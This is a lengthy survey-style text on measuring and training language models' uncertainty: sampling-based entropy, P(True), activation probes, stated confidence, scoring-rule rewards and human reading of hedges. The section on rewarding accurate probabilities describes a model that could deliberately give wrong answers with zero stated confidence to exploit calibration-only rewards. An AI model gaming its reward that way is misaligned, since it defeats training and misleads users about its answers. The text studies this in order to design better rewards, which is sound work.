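Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether it is better to spread a fixed number of samples over several paraphrases. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5.

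| Samples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six of one wording | 0.756 | 0.602 |
| One of each of six wordings | 0.803 | 0.620 |
| Twelve of one wording | 0.801 | 0.611 |
| Three of each of four wordings | 0.831 | 0.624 |

Sampling one answer to each of six paraphrases worked about as well as sampling twelve answers to a single wording. Paraphrasing and raising the sampling temperature both improved the AUROC, but only raising the temperature made the answers less accurate. Cox and colleagues call the improvement better calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination.

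Cox and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, using a measure based on how widely the answers' meanings vary. With twelve sampled answers to trivia questions, using six wordings of the question instead of one raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, but the base model's only from 0.875 to 0.881. The choice of wording accounted for more of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. They suggest that post-training made the model depend more on exact phrasing, though they compared only one pair of models, both now old.

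Paraphrasing a question can expose an error that depends on the wording, but not one that the model repeats however the question is worded.

### The probability of "true"

A model can also assess an answer after producing it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model a question and one of its own answers, then asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. Calculating it doesn't require adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the answer, and the score doesn't depend on the answer's length, but it does require access to token probabilities.

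Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration more than its discrimination. When the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was much more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. This gap was wider for larger models.

Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest this is because a model's own answers tend to lie near the boundary between those it would accept and those it would reject. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them improved its judgment on short questions, but less on programs and worked mathematics problems.

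In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.70, well below semantic entropy, even though the prompt included sampled answers and up to 20 examples marked true or false. P(True) did better with larger models, so the ranking could change as models improve. Like agreement between samples, P(True) can fail when a model has learned a misconception, because the model may judge it true.

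### Probes on internal activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from them, such as whether the model's answer will be right. A trained probe needs only one run of the model. Farquhar and colleagues trained such a probe on each model's last-layer activations. Its average AUROC was 0.69, and it did worse when its training questions came from different datasets than its test questions.

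Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict, before answering, whether it would be right. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which has the same effect as a soft label of two-thirds.

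The next table shows how well the predictions carried over to other tasks. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The mixed training covered every task in the table except GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, mixed training | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
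| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model gave low predictions for nearly all LAMBADA questions. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would give. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions well but was still poorly calibrated. A developer who uses such a predictor therefore needs graded questions from the subjects it will be used on.

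It is also unclear how much these predictions depend on the model itself, since a predictor could do well by learning which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, and some probably reflects the general difficulty of the questions.

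Correct answers are not always available for training. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kossen and colleagues work around this by training a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations. Once trained, the probe doesn't need repeated sampling, but like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model makes consistently.

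### Features for familiar names

A probe shows that activations carry information about errors, but not whether the model uses that information. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by changing the activations. The researchers first identified features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

Researchers found a group of features, active by default, that leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. When a question concerns someone the model has learned a lot about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and answers suppress these default features, and the model answers. When asked about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model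 replied that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without intervention when a model recognizes a name but doesn't know the relevant fact. In one case, the model attributed a famous paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who did not co-write it. His familiar name had partly suppressed the default refusal, although the model could not correctly name a paper by him. A detector based on name familiarity would miss this kind of error.

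In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues found similar signals in a base model. Changing those signals in the chat version could make it refuse questions about well-known subjects or invent facts about unknown ones. They conclude that post-training reused an existing mechanism. These experiments provide stronger evidence about causes than a probe can, but they cover few questions, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts.

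### A comparison of 80 models

Tao and colleagues compared three measures that each need only one reply, testing 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The measures were the average token probability of the whole reply, a confidence percentage written by the model, and the strength of hedging words such as "probably", which another language model scored. Averaged over all the models, hedging words had the best calibration and discrimination.

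The averages hide large differences between models. Token probabilities had a lower ECE than hedging words for all five of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. For GPT-4.1 itself, the ECE was 0.074 for token probabilities and 0.166 for hedging words. Hedging words had their largest advantage on weak models. For a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, they had an ECE of 0.457, while the other two measures were both above 0.74.

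For Qwen3 models, Tao and colleagues also measured how many of ten extra samples agreed with the original answer.

| Measure | ECE, 0.6 billion parameters | ECE, 32 billion | AUROC, 0.6 billion | AUROC, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.579 | 0.149 | 0.570 | 0.688 |
| Written percentage | 0.663 | 0.228 | 0.526 | 0.689 |
| Hedging words | 0.356 | 0.218 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Agreement of samples | 0.334 | 0.082 | 0.628 | 0.817 |

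Agreement was the best measure for the larger model, but it required generating ten more replies. The high AUROC of hedging words for the smallest model is misleading because the measure was partly detecting badly formed replies. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the scoring model tended to rate the resulting replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong.

Tao and colleagues also found that post-training improved all three measures in Qwen3, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it made calibration worse. Part of the difference may come from how they measured confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer options, while Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over a reply that included an explanation. Tao and colleagues discarded an average of 17% of replies because they could not extract an answer or a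 confidence from them, and they ran only a small experiment to check the model that scored hedging.

### Questions with several right answers

Agreement between samples indicates knowledge only when a question has one right answer. If someone asks a model to name a city in France, ten samples might name ten different cities, all correct. Semantic entropy would then be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. A model that guessed ten different birthdays for the same person would get the same score.

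The share of right answers can also overstate what a model knows. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number, one that is neither 1 nor prime, between 1 and 100. About three-quarters of the whole numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picked one at random would usually be right without knowing what "composite" means. P(IK) training would then label the question as mostly known.

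Abbasli and colleagues conclude that in open-ended tasks, the available signals often mix a model's ignorance with ambiguity. They attribute much of the uncertainty on TriviaQA, a standard test for these methods, to ambiguity in its questions and answers.

If a question is ambiguous, a system can clarify it before sampling. Liu and colleagues describe a method that generates several clarified versions of the question and compares the answers to each. In the earlier example of the capital of "this country", the answers would agree once a version named the country, which would show that the variation came from the question.

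A request to name any French city is clear but has many correct answers, so it needs a different measure. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) points out that the probability a model assigns to "true" can handle several correct answers, because it concerns only the answer given. A model could assign 0.95 to "true" for both Lyon and Marseille, even if it would name each in only a tenth of its replies.

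## What language models say about their own confidence

When a language model says it is 90% confident, it generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its reply, so the number is not guaranteed to match how often such answers are right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

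A language model's stated confidence can be informative if the network's internal state reflects how likely the answer is to be right and that state influences the number it gives. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for a measure of how well each answer agreed with three extra samples. The models made nine and eight errors, so a few different questions could change these figures a lot. Asking again about the same answers in equivalent words moved the stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and moved it across an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of answers.

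### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Larger tests find that models are overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident when solving logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam and when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were false. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. The 9-point gap between average confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions.

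These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by only 46 percentage points from the narrowest range to the widest, while the actual probability rose by 82.

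Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described in people in 1977. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, regression to the mean. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less with difficulty than accuracy does.

Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. A forecaster correctly identifies a question's difficulty 75% of the time. Of the questions that look easy, $0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 80\%$ get right answers, and of those that look hard, 60% do. A forecaster who states 80% and 60% is therefore perfectly calibrated, but will seem underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones if the questions are sorted by their true difficulty.

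| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 90% |
| Hard | 65% | 50% |
| All | 70% | 70% |

The hard-easy effect therefore does not prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated. But this kind of noise cannot explain why the models were overconfident by 9 points overall. It also explains the LifeEval results less well than those of other tests, because the LifeEval question states the range, which indicates how hard the task is. The noise would have to arise when the model turns that difficulty into a number.

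Some models were much better than others at lowering their confidence as difficulty rose. The last column of the next table shows how many points overconfidence rises, on average, when the best achievable probability falls by one point. It is 0 if confidence falls by the same amount and about 1 if confidence does not change.

| Model | Actual probability | Stated confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
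|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The first three are reasoning models. The five reasoning models in the study averaged 0.17 in the last column, and the six others averaged 0.73. Stated confidence correlated with the actual probability at 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The reasoning models also rounded less, giving a multiple of 5% in 61% of replies, compared with 91% for the others. They were also mostly newer and larger, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

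Michael and colleagues also compared written percentages with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The written percentages were slightly better calibrated, the reverse of what Terranova and colleagues found. The models in this test reasoned before answering, and once a model's reasoning concludes that the answer is C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning is poor.

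### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, uses 200 multiple-choice questions that its creators keep private so that models cannot train on them. A quarter are puzzles about physical objects and a quarter are calculations. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The rest ask for details that only someone who was there should know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave each answer a probability from 0 to 100.

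The next table shows some of the results. Its last column is $a(1-a)$, the Brier score of a forecaster who has the same accuracy $a$ but gives every answer a confidence of $a$.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
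| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score among the models, at 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was due more to its higher accuracy. Compared with giving the same confidence for every answer, varying the confidence improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 0.040, Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.079 and the human tester's by 0.103. By this measure, the person was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had given 55% confidence every time. Nearly all its ratings were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

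Five of the 15 models had Brier scores above (worse than) 0.1875, the expected score for blind guessing with 25% confidence. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite did worse than both older Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort. At high effort it was 0.121, which differs from the standard-effort score by no more than the variation between runs.

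The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. It also contains an error, because the volunteer's reported accuracies in the four equally large categories (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not 70.5%.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models typically gave a confidence of 25% but were right far more often than that. Some of the wrong options may therefore have been easy to rule out. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider this underconfidence safer than overconfidence, but it also means the category doesn't fully test what it was designed to test. Neither ConfidenceBench nor LifeEval includes the models that led AA-Omniscience in December 2026, so their rankings describe an earlier generation of models.

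### How a model arrives at the number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated when a model forms its confidence rating. They had Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answer trivia questions and then choose a confidence level. They then copied the model's activations at one position in the text from a question with a low rating to the same position for a question with a high rating, or the reverse. Doing this at the line break directly after the answer moved the rating towards that of the other question, but doing it one token later did not.

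The effect of the line break peaked at earlier layers of the network than the effect of the position where the model writes its rating. This suggests that the network evaluates an answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result, and retrieves that result for the rating. The stored signal also explained differences between ratings that token probabilities did not. Stated confidence is therefore more than an imitation of how people talk, at least in this model, but the evaluation was only moderately good, with an AUROC of 0.71.

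A language model's activations may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state as a percentage. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the cosine of the angle between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean right angles.

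Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to use it when it writes its confidence as a percentage. The right angle between the two directions in the network does not prove this on its own, because values along them can still rise and fall together. Height and weight are at right angles on a graph, yet tall people tend to be heavier. The written percentages were nevertheless poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) on competition mathematics of 0.149 for Llama, 0.351 for Mistral and 0.360 for Qwen.

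To correct the percentages, Miao and Ungar used the first probe to estimate the chance of a right answer. They then pushed the activations along the stated-confidence direction far enough that the written number should match this estimate. The ECE fell to 0.037, 0.033 and 0.107, which shows that the direction controls the number the model writes. But the improvement in calibration comes from the probe, and anyone who can run the probe could read its estimate directly. The method also averages 50 written ratings for each question.

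Miao and Ungar report a second effect when one prompt asks the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. The directions for high confidence and high accuracy pointed away from each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63, while a prompt that asked only for a rating gave values up to +0.26. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name doesn't fit the experiment well, because the prompt asked for the rating first and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem must have caused the change. For a similar reason, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) separates the two tasks. It shows a model ten questions and asks how many it could answer, without having it answer any.

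Specific components inside a model also raise its stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for these components in two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They collected wrong answers in which the model had stated high confidence and replaced each one in the conversation with the correct answer. They kept the cases where this substitution shifted the model toward lower confidence ratings, then looked for the components responsible for the difference.

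Most of these components were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important were the same across three sets of questions. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings in the selected cases. Zhao and colleagues then altered the ten most important components and tested the models on all the questions. The table gives Llama's results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

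| Change to the ten components | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Moderate push towards lower confidence | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Output replaced by a fixed average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

The most drastic change gave the lowest ECE but not the lowest Brier score, which suggests that it removed useful information along with the excess confidence. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the best setting reduced ECE by only 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama. In a brief check, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had components in similar places, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in the largest models.

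Zhao and colleagues argue that these components respond to the model having given an answer, largely regardless of whether the answer is right. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding of a real evaluation, but a network could contain both, with a general increase in confidence added to a signal that varies with the answer. Model size might also explain the difference, since Gemma is about nine times the size of the two small models.

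Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched training text for the source of the confidence ratings that models give. For each rating, they found ten training passages that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence level. They then estimated which passages had more influence on the rating. In OLMo2-7B, an open model with public training data, passages about the topic had more influence 1.42 times as often as passages about confidence did. In the larger OLMo2-13B, the ratio was 0.78, so generic passages about confidence had more influence more often. The estimates are noisy for single questions and cover only a tiny part of the training data.

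### Whether "probably" matches the model's own doubt

Most replies contain no percentage, so any doubt has to show in the wording. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines a faithful reply as one whose wording matches the model's own confidence. If a reply makes $n$ claims, $d_i$ is how definite the wording of claim $i$ is, from 0 to 1, and $c_i$ is the model's confidence in it, then

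$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |d_i - c_i|$$

Agreement among repeated answers can serve as $c_i$. In the earlier bridge example, a model gives 1931 as the opening year in 40% of its answers. Three possible replies would score as follows, with illustrative values for their wording.

| Reply | Definiteness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| It probably opened in 1931. | 0.7 | 0.7 |
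| It may have been 1931, but I'm not sure. | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Faithfulness can be low because a model hedges too much or too little. It differs from accuracy, since a model that flatly states the same misconception in every sample gets a perfect score of 1. A high average can also mislead, because a model that never hedges scores as high as its answers are consistent. If 80% of its repeated answers agree on average, it scores 0.8 without hedging at all.

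Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* that even strong models typically reply without hedges, or with hedges that do not reflect how much their answers vary. To address this, they sample a model's answers, add hedges to them, and train the model on the result. The training aims to change only the wording, so that the model still gives each answer as often as before.

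Training on numbers can also improve hedges. *ConfTuner* (2025) trained models to write percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" instead. Discrimination fell slightly, perhaps because three levels convey less than percentages do. The trained models could also write phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". For scoring, GPT-4o estimated the confidence these phrases implied, and its estimates may not match a human reader's.

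### Rewarding an accurate probability

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write a probability $q$ after its answer and subtracted the squared error of that probability from the reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

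$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is the expected Brier score, which was $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states the true chance, $q = p$, and any other $q$ lowers the reward. When $q = p$, the reward is $p^2$, so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

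| Chance of being right | Stated probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence in it, which earns a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could teach models to do this.

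The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but it would not work as a replacement for the squared error. With it, the expected reward for an honest model is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is −0.07 at $p = 0.6$ and stays below zero until $p$ reaches about 0.65. A model whose best answer had a 60% chance of being right would therefore do better to give an answer that was certain to be wrong and state zero confidence in it, for a reward of zero. Damani and colleagues show that bounded proper rules other than the squared error can work if the reward for correctness is large enough.

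They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required combining facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs so that some answers would be uncertain. The next table compares the usual reward with the new one on questions of the same kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy, same kind | ECE, same kind | AUROC, same kind | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
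|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the usual reward, the model's stated confidence contained no information about which answers were right. The new reward corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy. On familiar questions, however, most of the improvement came from a better average level of confidence. The Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 the model would get by stating 62% confidence every time.

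The new training also had the model reason in writing about its uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason this way lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the newly trained model to skip this step raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the length of its replies by more than half.

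The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on the other datasets is still high. When the model gave incompatible answers to the same question on repeated attempts, the probabilities it assigned to them often added up to more than 1. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the new reward lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. First training the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty lowered it to 0.08, but also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

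Later work keeps the same basic reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the model's expressed confidence in its reasoning to its confidence in its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) aims to train models to reason about a distribution of answers instead of only the most likely one. This could help with the incompatible answers, since the probabilities in a single distribution have to add up to 1.

### What confidence training teaches

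A model can lower its squared error by learning which answers are right, or by learning something that usually accompanies right answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to distinguish between the two. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The correlation between the models' written estimates and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

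Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the model's consistency, which measures how concentrated its probabilities are on one option. With $M$ options and entropy $H$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, its consistency is 0.69 whether or not that option is correct. Its accuracy, as Yax and colleagues define it, is 0.9 if the option is correct and 0.03 if it is not. Questions that a model reliably gets wrong therefore show whether the prediction follows consistency or accuracy.

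On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own success had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model often predicted success on questions that it almost always got wrong. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions, and across all the models and datasets, predictions followed consistency more closely as questions became less like those in training. Predictions also followed consistency when Yax and colleagues took models trained on arithmetic and tested them on science or medicine.

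Training therefore seems to teach a model how often it is right on familiar kinds of question, and to rely on the consistency of its answers elsewhere. Consistent answers are more often right, so this helps, but like repeated sampling it misses errors that the model makes every time. Yax and colleagues read the predictions from a probe rather than from stated confidence, and after this training their models could no longer answer questions. Damani and colleagues' model answers first and then reasons about its uncertainty, so it may learn something more, though its weaker results on other subjects fit the same pattern.

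The choice of training examples also matters, as a negative result in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows. Cacioli studied Gemma 3 4B, which gave almost every answer near-maximum confidence. He had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn false answers.

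That filter removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. After training, AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered plan called for the project to stop at that point. Cacioli then departed from the plan and repeated the training without the filter, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the confidence values between questions as a control, the AUROC was 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format alone. On multiple-choice questions from other subjects, the AUROC was only 0.616.

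The paper calls its training signal self-consistency, but the signal is a count of right answers, which requires reference labels. It is therefore closer to the "I know" labels that Kadavath and colleagues used. The ten samples appear to separate right from wrong almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, because of this same count. A user without the reference answers could measure only how much the samples agreed.

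Even the successful version was poorly calibrated. It gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, because it had answered most of the training questions correctly either all ten times or never. Answers rated 5% were right 22% of the time, and those rated 95% were right 77% of the time. Replacing the two ratings with 22% and 77% would make stated confidence match accuracy on average, but accuracy would still be about 7.5 points lower than before the training.

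## How people read a machine's expressions of confidence

A well-calibrated probability can still mislead a reader who misunderstands what it refers to. Suppose a system is 70% sure that a certain drug relieves migraines, and it is right on 70% of the questions it answers with that confidence. A reader who sees "70%" may wrongly conclude that the drug works for 70% of patients.

If the system writes "likely" instead of a number, the reader has to turn the word back into a number. The user in an earlier example gains 1 point by acting on a right answer and loses 4 by acting on a wrong one, so they should act only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. If the system means 70% by "likely" but the user reads it as 85%, the user will act, and the expected score is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$.

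### What "likely" and "possible" mean

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described in 1964 how his colleagues had used the same phrase to mean different odds. A 1951 intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the people who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from international climate reports on people in 24 countries and found that readers consistently took the probability phrases to mean something closer to 50% than intended. Printing a numerical range beside each phrase reduced this error.

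Some phrases are much clearer than others. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, cite a survey in which "highly likely" had a median reading of 90%, and they say people tend to agree on such phrases. "Possible" is an exception, since in earlier research some people read it as close to 0% and others as close to 50%. Its average of about 37% therefore describes few of them.

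Language models use words such as "likely" and "possible" roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 96%, compared with 85% for people, so the models treat the two words more like exact opposites.

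That test used the words on their own. An earlier study, described by Petridis and colleagues, tested them in full sentences and found that models give the same word a higher number when it qualifies a statement they would rate as true. This bias is much larger in models than in people. A model that passes on someone else's "possible" may therefore mix in its own estimate of whether the statement is true.

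### The gap between a model's confidence and its reader's

Most users see only a model's text and have to guess its confidence from that. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The 301 participants saw answers from three models, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

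| Confidence measured | ECE, GPT-3.5 | ECE, PaLM 2 | ECE, GPT-4o | AUROC, GPT-3.5 | AUROC, PaLM 2 | AUROC, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers', wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, and on the multiple-choice questions they were also badly overconfident. The choice of questions may exaggerate the overconfidence, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a broad sample of trivia but on only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who knew its usual accuracy would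 have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions does not explain the readers' low AUROC, since the model's own probabilities did much better on the same questions.

Longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers but no better at judging which answers were correct. Some participants saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest were bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The AUROC, which measures how well readers' confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements.

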